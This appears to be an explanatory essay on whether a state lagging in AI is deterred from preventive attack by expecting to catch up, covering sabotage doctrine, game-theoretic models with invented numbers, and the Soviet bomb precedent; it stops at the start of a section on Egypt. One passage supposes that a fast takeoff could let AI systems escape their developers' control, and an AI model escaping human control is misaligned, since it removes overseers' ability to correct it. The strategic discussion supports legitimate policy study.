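# Whether expecting to catch up in AI makes a lagging state less likely to attack

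## What is a preventive attack, and what is a fast follower in AI?

A preventive attack is a use of force today to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Great powers that feared decline have sometimes started wars for this reason, and in recent years a small group of researchers has asked whether artificial intelligence could lead them to do so again. Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that several American companies openly say they want to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. If they succeed well before anyone else, the United States could gain a great deal of power over China and Russia, perhaps permanently. A Chinese or Russian government that saw this coming might use force to stop the American effort while it still could.

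A lagging state might also decide to wait. A fast follower is a state or company that reproduces a capability soon after another develops it. A state that expects to have the same technology within about a year has much less reason to risk a war over who gets it first. How much does that expectation restrain a lagging state, and what happens to the restraint when catching up starts to look impossible? The leading state, the one whose developers have the most capable AI, is currently the United States. China is the closest lagging state, and Russia and others are much further behind.

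### Preventive and pre-emptive attacks

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker in the future than it is today and would rather fight while its odds are better. Political scientists call this the preventive motive. An example is bombing a half-built reactor because it might yield a weapon in five years. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, answers an enemy attack that leaders believe is imminent, as when a state bombs an airfield because the bombers on it are fuelling up.

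Writers on AI often use these terms loosely. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a strike on an unfinished AI project preemptive because it comes before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also use the term preemption, and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Under the definitions above, both papers describe preventive attacks, since no enemy strike is on its way. Hendrycks and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, would probably reject that label. They argue that a bid for total dominance through AI can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a kind of self-defence. Whether a lagging state's leaders agree depends a good deal on how long they expect the rival's dominance to last.

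### What a lagging state has to fear

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Katzke and Futerman use "superintelligence" to mean a system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither term has a sharp boundary, which is one reason nobody can say exactly when a worried state would act.

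Developers train such systems with compute, the processing power of very large numbers of specialised chips. Compute is expensive and hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja describe hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Weights fit in files, so a thief can copy them. A lagging state would therefore target the compute to slow its rival, or the weights to catch up.

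The debate centres on the fear that the leading state will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state with this advantage could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for it. Military capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match gradual progress with their own projects. The AI would also have to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that now protects the great powers from one another. These conditions are demanding, and Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible at all.

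A leap in AI capabilities, if one happens, would most plausibly come from AI doing AI research. Once systems can design their successors with little human help, capabilities might jump within months or less. In this scenario, called a fast takeoff, a lead that looked small at first could become enormous.

### The argument that rivals will resort to sabotage

Proposals to use force against AI development first came from people worried about safety. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. He wrote that its signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce it, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts.

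In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman argued that an American race to superintelligence would carry a serious risk of war with China or Russia, unless those rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, never found out about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. The last exception resembles the later fast-follower argument but is more demanding, because it requires a rival that hopes to finish first, while a fast follower would accept finishing second.

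Most of the later literature responds to a proposal published in March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that rivals would respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. It called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to disrupt a rival's project before it succeeds. The paper offered MAIM as both a forecast and advice. It argued that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, and that they should make the standoff safer by agreeing on graded responses and letting one another see enough of their AI projects to avoid attacking by mistake.

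Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviewed the literature that followed (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar.
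2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development to avoid it.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

Here, losing nearly all its power means that the Communist Party has fallen or that China is no longer a great power. Delaney puts about 70% on the first premise, about 60% on the second given the first, and about 60% on the third given the other two. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that the dynamic slows AI development by at least six months.

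The third premise is about how Washington reacts, so the likelihood of a damaging Chinese attack depends only on the first two, which give 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. That is high, and it is one analyst's judgement. One commenter on Delaney's essay would raise the first figure to 90%, arguing that hacking and biological weapons will alert Beijing to AI long before superintelligence arrives. Another thought 70% too high, because senior party officials would find the whole idea outlandish. Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios for how a preventive war might start and judge the probability low in absolute terms. The two assessments are closer than they look, because an attack can satisfy Delaney's second premise without starting a war.

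### From cyberattack to missile strike

Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays American AI development by six months or more, and ranks the possible methods by severity. The least severe is a cyberattack on training runs and data centres, followed by sabotage that nobody can trace to a government, the assassination of leading researchers, and conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid. The most severe is the use of nuclear weapons, either against AI facilities or high in the atmosphere to disable electronics across a continent. China is much less likely to choose the more severe methods. One commenter on the essay thought lower-level sabotage was about 95% likely and direct strikes about 20%.

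Fear of escalation explains much of that gap. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Missiles are also risky because the United States apparently could not tell a conventional Chinese long-range missile from a nuclear one in flight. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but that was part of a conflict already under way. A strike on American soil to halt an AI project would be a far larger step.

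Expecting to catch up may not affect all these methods equally. It should discourage destructive attacks, especially those that risk war, such as missile strikes. But a state that plans to follow by stealing weights will break into its rival's networks anyway. A commenter who defended MAIM against Wildeford and Delaney described such theft as arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap.

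### The fast follower's alternative

A lagging state can close the gap by four routes, and it can use several of them together:

- Distillation: it trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, so that the new model acquires some of the same abilities.
- Open weights: it downloads weights that a developer has published for anyone to use, and builds on them.
- Espionage: it steals weights that the developer has kept secret, or the methods behind them.
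- Independent research: its own scientists reach the same capability with their own ideas and compute.

The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Wildeford and Delaney had already argued that a short lag could leave MAIM without a purpose. If AI improves without sudden jumps, or if China can steal AI technology it cannot build itself, no country may ever hold a lead big enough to dominate the rest.

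In his later review, Delaney lists this among the reasons against the second premise. He writes that China may be confident that it can follow fast. If takeoff is fairly slow, or if the lagging state can still steal model weights once AI is speeding up its own development, the leader may never gain a large lead. Without a large lead, there would be no decisive advantage for an attack to prevent. But he adds that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models.

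The first premise describes what China expects if the United States alone has superintelligence. The fast-follower objection does not dispute the fear of superintelligence, but denies that this situation will come about. A Chinese leader could accept the premise and remain calm because he does not believe the United States will be alone for long. Delaney makes the same point when he says that the gap in capabilities is what counts, and that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not give the United States supremacy. It is unclear how far Delaney's 60% already allows for this possibility. When he explains the figure, he mentions the psychological and institutional difficulty of starting an attack, but not catching up.

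Defenders of MAIM accept part of the objection. The commenter who answered Wildeford and Delaney agreed that both sides would have less incentive to attack if the gap between them were sure to stay small. Defenders and critics disagree about whether anyone could be sure of that. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into a leap that leaves rivals far behind.

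### Catching up, and expecting to

Whether a lagging state will catch up in AI depends on chips, security and the pace of research. These prospects can affect a decision to attack only through what the few people making it believe at the time. A government that wrongly expects to catch up will hold back, and may learn too late that the gap has become permanent. If it wrongly expects to stay behind, it may attack over a lead that would have faded by itself.

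Patell and Guest apply the same reasoning to the threat itself. A decisive advantage may be technically impossible, but a government that believes in it may still go to war. They also observe that adversaries might think an American advantage is only temporary, because they expect to catch up or gain some other strength. Reassurance from Washington would then have to hold only until the situation changed. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, likewise considers perceptions at least as important as reality. Drawing on RAND's work on preventive attack, Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 430* that if the race makes war more likely only when people believe in powerful AI, then explaining powerful AI to policymakers is itself risky.

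Restraint is hard to interpret because a government may leave its rival's data centres alone for several reasons. It may expect to match them, doubt that superintelligence is coming, or fear retaliation. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. That view is as consistent with disbelief in a sudden leap as it is with confidence in catching up. The difference matters because a dramatic American breakthrough could quickly end the disbelief but leave the confidence in place.

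Russia's leaders have far less reason than China's to be confident of catching up in AI. Delaney suggests that Russia may be more likely to have a reason to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that states with weak AI programmes, including Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

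## Why would expecting to catch up make an attack less attractive?

Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so two governments that roughly agree on how it would end should both prefer to settle for something like that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon found two main reasons why leaders who weigh gains and losses sensibly sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is that they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal that both would prefer to war, since no higher authority will enforce it. Political scientists call this inability the commitment problem, and most arguments about preventive attack start from it.

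### Promises that a stronger state would break

Suppose a lagging state expects its rival to become much more powerful. The rival could promise not to exploit its new position, and both states would be better off if the promise held. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know the promise will be worthless once the rival dominates.

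Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this leads to war. By fighting now, a temporarily strong state could secure a permanent share of whatever it and its rival are dividing. To keep the peace, the rival has to promise it at least as much. But the rival is growing stronger and may later want to break that promise. If the shift in power is "sufficiently large and rapid", the rival is certain to want to. The temporarily strong state foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. Fearon had described several kinds of commitment problem, and Powell argues that the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks.

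To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose two states divide 100 units of benefit in each of two periods. If they fight today, the declining state wins with a probability of 0.7, the winner takes everything in both periods, and each side loses 20 units from the fighting. Attacking today is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining state. If it waits, its probability of winning falls to 0.1. It would lose 10 units from fighting in the second period, so a war then would be worth nothing to it (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), and the rival would have no reason to concede anything. Even if the rival hands over all 100 units in the first period, peace is worth only 100, so the declining state attacks. The rival would be willing to promise another 30 units in the second period to avoid the war, but nothing could force it to keep that promise.

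If the odds instead fall only to 0.5, fighting in the second period would be worth 40, so the rival would have to concede at least that much. Peace could then be worth up to 140, and the two states can find a bargain.

A lagging state that expects to match its rival's AI soon is in something like this second position. It expects a smaller shift in power, because the rival will not get far ahead. It also expects a shorter one, so its period of weakness would cover only a small part of the future that the two states are bargaining over. The argument applies even if the lagging state is the weaker one today, as long as it could achieve more by force now than later.

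### Four variables in the decision to attack

Burdette and Demelash apply this reasoning to AI. Their framework, which Clark quotes, has four variables:

- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective different kinds of preventive attack would be
- what those attacks would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as open war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

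They conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. A state that expects to catch up doesn't expect that advantage to last. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly describes the fear behind an all-out race as the expectation that the first mover's advantage will be overwhelming and enduring.

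Clark points to slow diffusion as another reason a lagging state might stay calm. If AI spreads gradually into the economy and the armed forces, that state may feel that it has time, even if the leading state's best model is much better than its own. The leading state may need years to turn its model into factories and weapons, and the lagging state can use those years to catch up.

The prospect of catching up also changes the effect of the fourth variable, the belief that war with a rival is bound to come. A leader who believes this normally has a reason to fight early. If he also expects his country to close the gap in two years, he should prefer to fight later, if at all.

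An essay in Military Strategy Magazine contrasts preventive war with balancing, in which a declining state builds up its own power to keep pace. A state that balances has to live with the danger its rival poses, and its safety depends partly on that rival's decisions. Preventive war tempts leaders because it seems to offer a way out of that position. Copying a rival's AI, as a fast follower does, is a cheap form of balancing because the rival has already paid for the discoveries. But the follower still has to live with the danger until it catches up, so the appeal of an attack depends a good deal on how confident it is of doing so.

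### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much confidence might be enough. The numbers are only an illustration and do not estimate anything about real states. A lagging state considers five quantities:

- *L*, the loss it would suffer if its rival gained lasting dominance and used it
- *q*, the chance that the rival would use that dominance
- *p*, the chance of catching up in time without attacking
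- *s*, the chance that an attack would work
- *c*, the cost of the attack, including any retaliation.

If the state does nothing, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*qL*. An attack that works removes this loss, so attacking is worth *s*(1 − *p*)*qL* on average. The attack pays only if

*s*(1 − *p*)*qL* > *c*.

These quantities correspond closely to the four variables. *L* and *p* describe the shift in power, *s* is the effectiveness of the attack, *c* is its cost, and *q* reflects how inevitable conflict seems.

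The first example is an open military strike, with *L* = 100, *q* = 0.5, *s* = 0.4 and *c* = 15. The product of *s*, *q* and *L* is 20, so the strike is worthwhile only if 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 15, which requires *p* to be below 0.25. A government that sees a one-in-three chance of catching up in time should therefore not launch it.

Covert sabotage is less likely to work than a strike, but the attacker loses much less by trying it. With *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 2, sabotage is worthwhile if 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 2, which is true whenever *p* is below 0.8. For any *p* between 0.25 and 0.8, the same expectation of catching up makes the strike unattractive but leaves sabotage attractive.

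In this example, even a state with no hope of catching up (*p* = 0) does better with sabotage, which has a net value of 8, than with the strike, which has a net value of 5. It would launch the strike only if it had no covert option or had already tried one and failed.

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that defences that make success unlikely deter an attacker only if attacking has a high cost. If the cost is low, even a tiny chance of success may make an attack worthwhile. In the example, a state that gives itself an even chance of catching up would still gain from sabotage with a cost of 2 if the sabotage had more than an 8% chance of working.

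The thresholds move a lot when the other numbers change. If the lagging state is certain that its rival would use its dominance (*q* = 1), the strike is worthwhile for any *p* below about 0.63 and sabotage for any *p* below 0.9. If instead the feared loss is half as large, the strike is never worthwhile and the threshold for sabotage falls to 0.6. Halving the attacks' chance of success or doubling their cost has the same effect.

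Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging a preventive attack into protecting the targets, threatening to respond, and reassuring the rival. In the example, these lower *s*, raise *c* and lower *q*, respectively. Letting the rival believe it can catch up raises *p*, but a leading state rarely wants to do this. A leading state that tries to keep its rival far behind would have to make up for the lower *p* with better defences, stronger threats or more reassurance.

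The calculation also suggests that expecting to catch up has no influence when *c* is at least as large as *sqL*, because an attack is then not worthwhile even for a state that is sure to stay behind. For example, if fear of nuclear retaliation already makes a missile strike on American soil unthinkable for Beijing, expecting to catch up does not make such a strike any less likely. The expectation matters most for attacks with consequences serious enough that a state would need a strong reason to launch them, but not so serious that it would never do so.

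This argument assumes that leaders weigh risks calmly, and some do not. Mueller argues that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, but he also cites Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led to a disastrous attack. A government that regards foreign domination as worse than any other outcome would in effect be using a very large *L*, so it would need to be very confident of catching up before it felt safe.

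### Why a close follower might still use sabotage

The example assumes that an attack either ends the threat or achieves nothing. Most attacks on an AI programme would only delay it, and a delay helps to the extent that it improves the lagging state's chance of catching up in time. If *p′* is that chance after an attack, attacking is worthwhile when (*p′* − *p*)*qL* > *c*. The original formula is the special case in which *p′* = *p* + *s*(1 − *p*).

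Delaying the leader briefly is worth most to a state that is close behind. Suppose covert sabotage would set the leader back by six months. A follower five months behind could catch up in that time, but one three years behind would still be two and a half years behind. As a rough illustration, the delay might raise the close follower's chance of catching up from 0.7 to 0.9 and the distant follower's from 0.05 to 0.07. With *qL* = 50 as before, the delay is worth 10 to the close follower and 1 to the distant one. If the sabotage has a cost of 2, only the close follower gains from it.

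A state that expects to catch up has less reason to start a war, but if it has nearly caught up, it may have more reason than any other state to slow the leader slightly. That possibility weakens the claim that followers have no reason to attack. Mueller adds that covert attacks are hard to deter with threats of retaliation, because the attacker hopes to go unidentified. He also notes that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. A close follower, however, may need to slow the leader only slightly to catch up.

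The threat of retaliation in kind deters close followers more than distant ones. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly accept an exchange of attacks that damages both sides' AI sectors, much as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. The exchange becomes less appealing as the follower closes the gap, because its own AI programme is then worth nearly as much as its rival's. A close follower gains more from briefly delaying the leader, but it also loses more if the leader retaliates in kind. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the leader is to identify the attacker.

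An attack can also cut the lagging state off from the technology it copies. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect China to be better at using the technology. Preventive action could then look counterproductive to them, and espionage would be a priority. A strike on American data centres might destroy the models that Chinese developers learn from, and would almost certainly lead American companies to guard the rest more closely.

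The effect can be large enough to rule out an attack even if attacking would do the follower no other harm. Suppose a follower has a 0.6 chance of catching up in time, mostly by copying, and a strike would have a 0.4 chance of stopping the leader. If the strike fails, the leader locks down its models, and the follower's own research gives it only a 0.2 chance of catching up. Its chance of escaping dominance after a strike is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is lower than the 0.6 it has without attacking. These numbers are again invented, but the example shows that a state that depends on its rival's work has a reason for restraint that a self-sufficient state lacks.

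This reason is weaker when the attack is careful sabotage. A saboteur could try to spoil the training of the leading state's next model but leave the current one running, so the follower could keep learning from it. The main risk would then be discovery, because the leading state might respond by tightening its security.

### How large a lead would dominance require?

So far *p* has been the chance of catching up "in time", meaning before the leading state can turn its lead into dominance. A one-year lead is harmless if that takes five years, but if it takes only a few weeks, the follower may never get the chance to close the gap. The leader could use a temporary lead to stop others from catching up, for example by disabling their data centres. LawAI suggests in a commentary that if a country with AGI could immediately win a war against any other, it might be tempted to attack before its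 rivals had AGI too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead in AI would let one state dominate another. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels and think it may be fairly continuous, so that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who want their country to race often seem to assume instead that, at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone at the level below. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, a follower could remain a step or two behind indefinitely without being dominated.

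They give several reasons why a lead of many levels would be hard to build. Each advance at the frontier may cost more than the last, while followers can learn from existing models. Rivals can also steal advances that they cannot copy. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how quickly AI can help produce them. If AI gives no decisive advantage, even the loser of a race has less to fear, because the leader cannot dominate the others and they may catch up in time.

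One of their reasons for expecting leads to stay small does little to support the fast-follower argument. They expect rivals to keep leads small partly through sabotage and perhaps even missile strikes. A lagging state cannot conclude from this that it doesn't need to attack, because it would be counting on its own attacks to keep the gap small.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the objection that a fast takeoff could carry the leader through many levels at once. They reply that such rapid progress would make developers more likely to lose control of their systems, in which case no state would have an advantage to exploit. This is a good argument against racing, but it would hardly reassure a lagging state. An AI system that has escaped American control could be as dangerous to China as one still under it, and fear of such a system could itself be a reason to attack.

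Fearon instead asks how much a lagging state with nuclear weapons has to lose. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with superintelligence could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. A first strike meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces would require an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could test it beforehand. Even near-perfect missile defences would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or launch underwater drones at its ports. By his reasoning, even a state with an amazing defence industry would not be much more able to take over or coerce North Korea.

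If Fearon is right, *L* is much smaller for China and Russia than talk of total dominance implies. But he accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as one possibility. He also expects delays before armies can use an AI's ideas in the field, since they have to build equipment and learn to use it. Mueller similarly assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. Those years would give a follower time to catch up.

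A government under threat might not find Fearon's argument convincing. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon's argument is strong, but his own examples show how hard it is to set firm limits on what AI can do. He admits that he does not know what anyone could do about an imagined AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

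A promise of restraint is also easier to believe if it has to hold only until the lagging state catches up. The difficulties that Patell and Guest find with lasting promises show why. A public promise reassures a rival only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs what even an aggressive American government would gain by exploiting its advantage. If that advantage is permanent dominance, the gain could be enormous, and a penalty that looks heavy today might be trivial to a country made vastly richer by AI. With a lead of 18 months, the government would have less to gain, so a smaller penalty might be enough.

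Patell and Guest also point out that a government's intentions can change when new people take office or those in power change their minds. Many successive governments would have to keep a promise meant to last for decades, whereas a single administration might be able to keep one for 18 months.

However, a decisive strategic advantage is by definition lasting, so rivals could presumably catch up only if the leading state let them. The easier kind of reassurance is therefore available mainly when the lead is not decisive. When it might be, the leading state would have to promise to let its rivals catch up, and Powell's argument gives them reason to doubt that promise.

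### What formal models of AI races include

The formula above models one state's choice and holds its rival's behavior fixed. Researchers have also built several game-theoretic models of AI races, in which both sides can respond to each other. Most of these are about how fast states develop AI and leave out the option of attacking.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology afterwards. Both countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of speed. A fast follower, whose *B* would be close to *A*, would have little reason to race. But neither country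 in the model can sabotage the other's programme.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The model includes the gap in capability between them and the size of the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. In the model, a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are almost level, a situation the paper calls "preemption", although neither side attacks the other. Being close behind can therefore make a state both less afraid of domination and more eager to race.

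Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler table of payoffs. They begin with a game in which racing is always the better choice, and a state gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if nobody races. Because they have doubts about decisive advantage, they then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, so a state gets no more by racing than by holding back when the other state holds back.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include attacks. In Root's first model, the United States and China play once, and each sabotages the other even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. He then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the prospect of meeting again helps players cooperate in many games. Cooperation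 becomes possible when he adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue the wrong goals. His first result is consistent with the worked example, where a lagging state gains from sabotage that has few drawbacks unless it puts its chance of catching up at 80% or more.

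## Have weaker states held back before because they expected to catch up?

A clear precedent would be a state that was behind, could have attacked, expected to catch up, and held back for that reason. The Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949 comes closest. Only the United States had the atomic bomb, and Stalin's government did not attack while it hurried to build its own. But it had several other reasons to avoid a war, and it started one of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War before it had the bomb.

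### Stalin's timetable

Soviet leaders understood early what an American bomb would mean. As Avey recounts in *Tempting Fate*, a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, Stalin reportedly berated scientists in 1942 for suggesting that he ask Roosevelt about the American project. He thought it naïve to expect anyone to share information about "weapons that will dominate the world". The Soviets got the information from spies instead, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, who gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us".

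The scientists planned to finish in two and a half years, which would have meant early 1948. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, problems with the reactor that made the plutonium delayed them by eighteen months. They exploded a copy of the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after Stalin signed the order.

Stalin also said in public that the monopoly would not last. In written answers to a British journalist in September 1946, he conceded that the American monopoly was a threat but said that it "cannot long continue" and that use of the bomb would be prohibited. Durbrow (1946), in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*, cabled a translation to Washington. A fast follower would expect the monopoly to end, but Stalin had reason to say so whatever he believed. Avey shows that Soviet leaders feared the bomb in private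 but played it down in public to discourage Washington from using it as leverage. The crash programme is better evidence of what Stalin expected, because he poured resources into it while the Soviet economy was struggling.

Americans expected Moscow to take much longer to build a bomb. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never succeed. Intelligence analysts were more accurate, as Steury (2005) shows in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, but their forecasts got worse as they refined them.

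| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet scientists | 1945 | early 1948 |
| Groves | about the end of the war | in 20 years |
| Truman | about the end of the war | never |
| American intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| American intelligence | December 1947 | probably not before 1953 |
| American intelligence | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

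The analysts repeated the last of these forecasts on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

Steury traces the error mainly to an underestimate of the Soviet uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, the Americans and British had bought up foreign supplies, and Western governments were restricting exports of equipment. Yet an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the Soviet programme must be going badly. But the Soviets were mining poorer but usable ore in the Urals. They also knew for certain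 that a bomb would work, an advantage any follower has over a pioneer.

Stalin's own forecast, rather than Washington's, mattered for Soviet restraint. American forecasts implied that the US nuclear monopoly would last about eight years, and possibly forever, but Stalin was planning for less than three. His confidence may have slipped when the work fell behind, though. A 1948 American memorandum in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* mentions a report that "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

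### The Berlin blockade

For most of the American nuclear monopoly, Stalin avoided direct confrontation with the United States. Avey lists several retreats. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan and dropped the request when Truman refused. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, two months late, and soon gave up pressing Turkey for control of the straits leading to the Black Sea. He gave the Greek communists little help, and until late 1947 he told the French and Italian parties to work within coalition governments.

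On 24 June 1948, Soviet forces cut the last land and water routes between western Germany and the western sectors of Berlin. Avey calls this puzzling, as a believer in the fast-follower argument would, because the Soviet bomb program was well advanced and Stalin could have waited until he was able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Stalin chose not to wait because the United States, Britain and France were about to create a West German state and tie it to a western bloc, and each month of delay would have made this harder to stop. Expecting to match a rival's weapon evidently does not make a government willing to wait on every other issue. By the same reasoning, a Chinese government confident of matching American AI might still fight over Taiwan if it believed it was losing its chance there.

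The blockade was milder than it could have been. Soviet forces left the air corridors open, did not jam the radars that guided the airlift, and kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed flights into the city. They also let food and coal reach West Berlin from the surrounding Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers, three months before his scientists tested the bomb.

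Avey attributes some of this caution to fear of American nuclear weapons, but he admits there is little direct evidence of how that fear affected decisions about Berlin. He also reports no case in which Stalin put off a confrontation until the Soviet bomb was ready. The historian David Holloway, whom Avey quotes, concluded that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because it feared seeming weak.

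### What else kept the Soviet Union from attacking

The Soviet Union lacked long-range bombers and an ocean-going navy, so it could not strike the United States or stop American factories from making more bombs. In the earlier calculation, *s*, the chance that an attack would work, was close to zero, so even a government with no hope of catching up would not have attacked the American nuclear plants.

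The Soviet Union could instead have tried to seize Western Europe before the American arsenal grew. The Red Army had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster about ten on the continent. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in six months, and some thought it would take only two. The best time to attack would have been early. Avey gives estimates of 9 American nuclear weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack after taking over the bomber force in late 1948, no bomber crew hit the target.

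Stalin did not attack during this window, perhaps partly because he expected a Soviet bomb. But there are other strong explanations. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany and was still rebuilding. American output per person was about five times the Soviet level in 1945. A Soviet invasion would have led to a long war with this much more productive country, with atomic bombs falling on Soviet cities throughout. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff was nervous about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do.

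The small size of the American arsenal also made waiting safer. Soviet intelligence probably knew roughly how many bombs there were, and Stalin concluded that the United States was unlikely to attack without warning because so few bombs could not win a war. The strength of his army in Europe protected him further.

The expectation of catching up therefore explains little of Stalin's restraint. It probably made the American monopoly easier to bear and gave him a way to respond to his fear without fighting. But even without it, exhaustion and the prospect of atomic bombing would most likely have kept the peace for some years. The expectation also didn't make him feel safe. After the Soviet test, he remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the country might have had an atomic bomb "tested" on it.

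Catching up was also easier to define for nuclear weapons than it is for AI. A copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, no matter how much American designs had improved, but a copied AI model may be out of date within months.

### Egypt and the reactor at Dimona

Egypt in the 1960s had a much poorer chance of matching its rival than the Soviet Union did, and it had a target within reach. In December 1960 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, announced that Israel was building a research reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, responded by pledging to wage preventive war if Israel tried to develop nuclear weapons.

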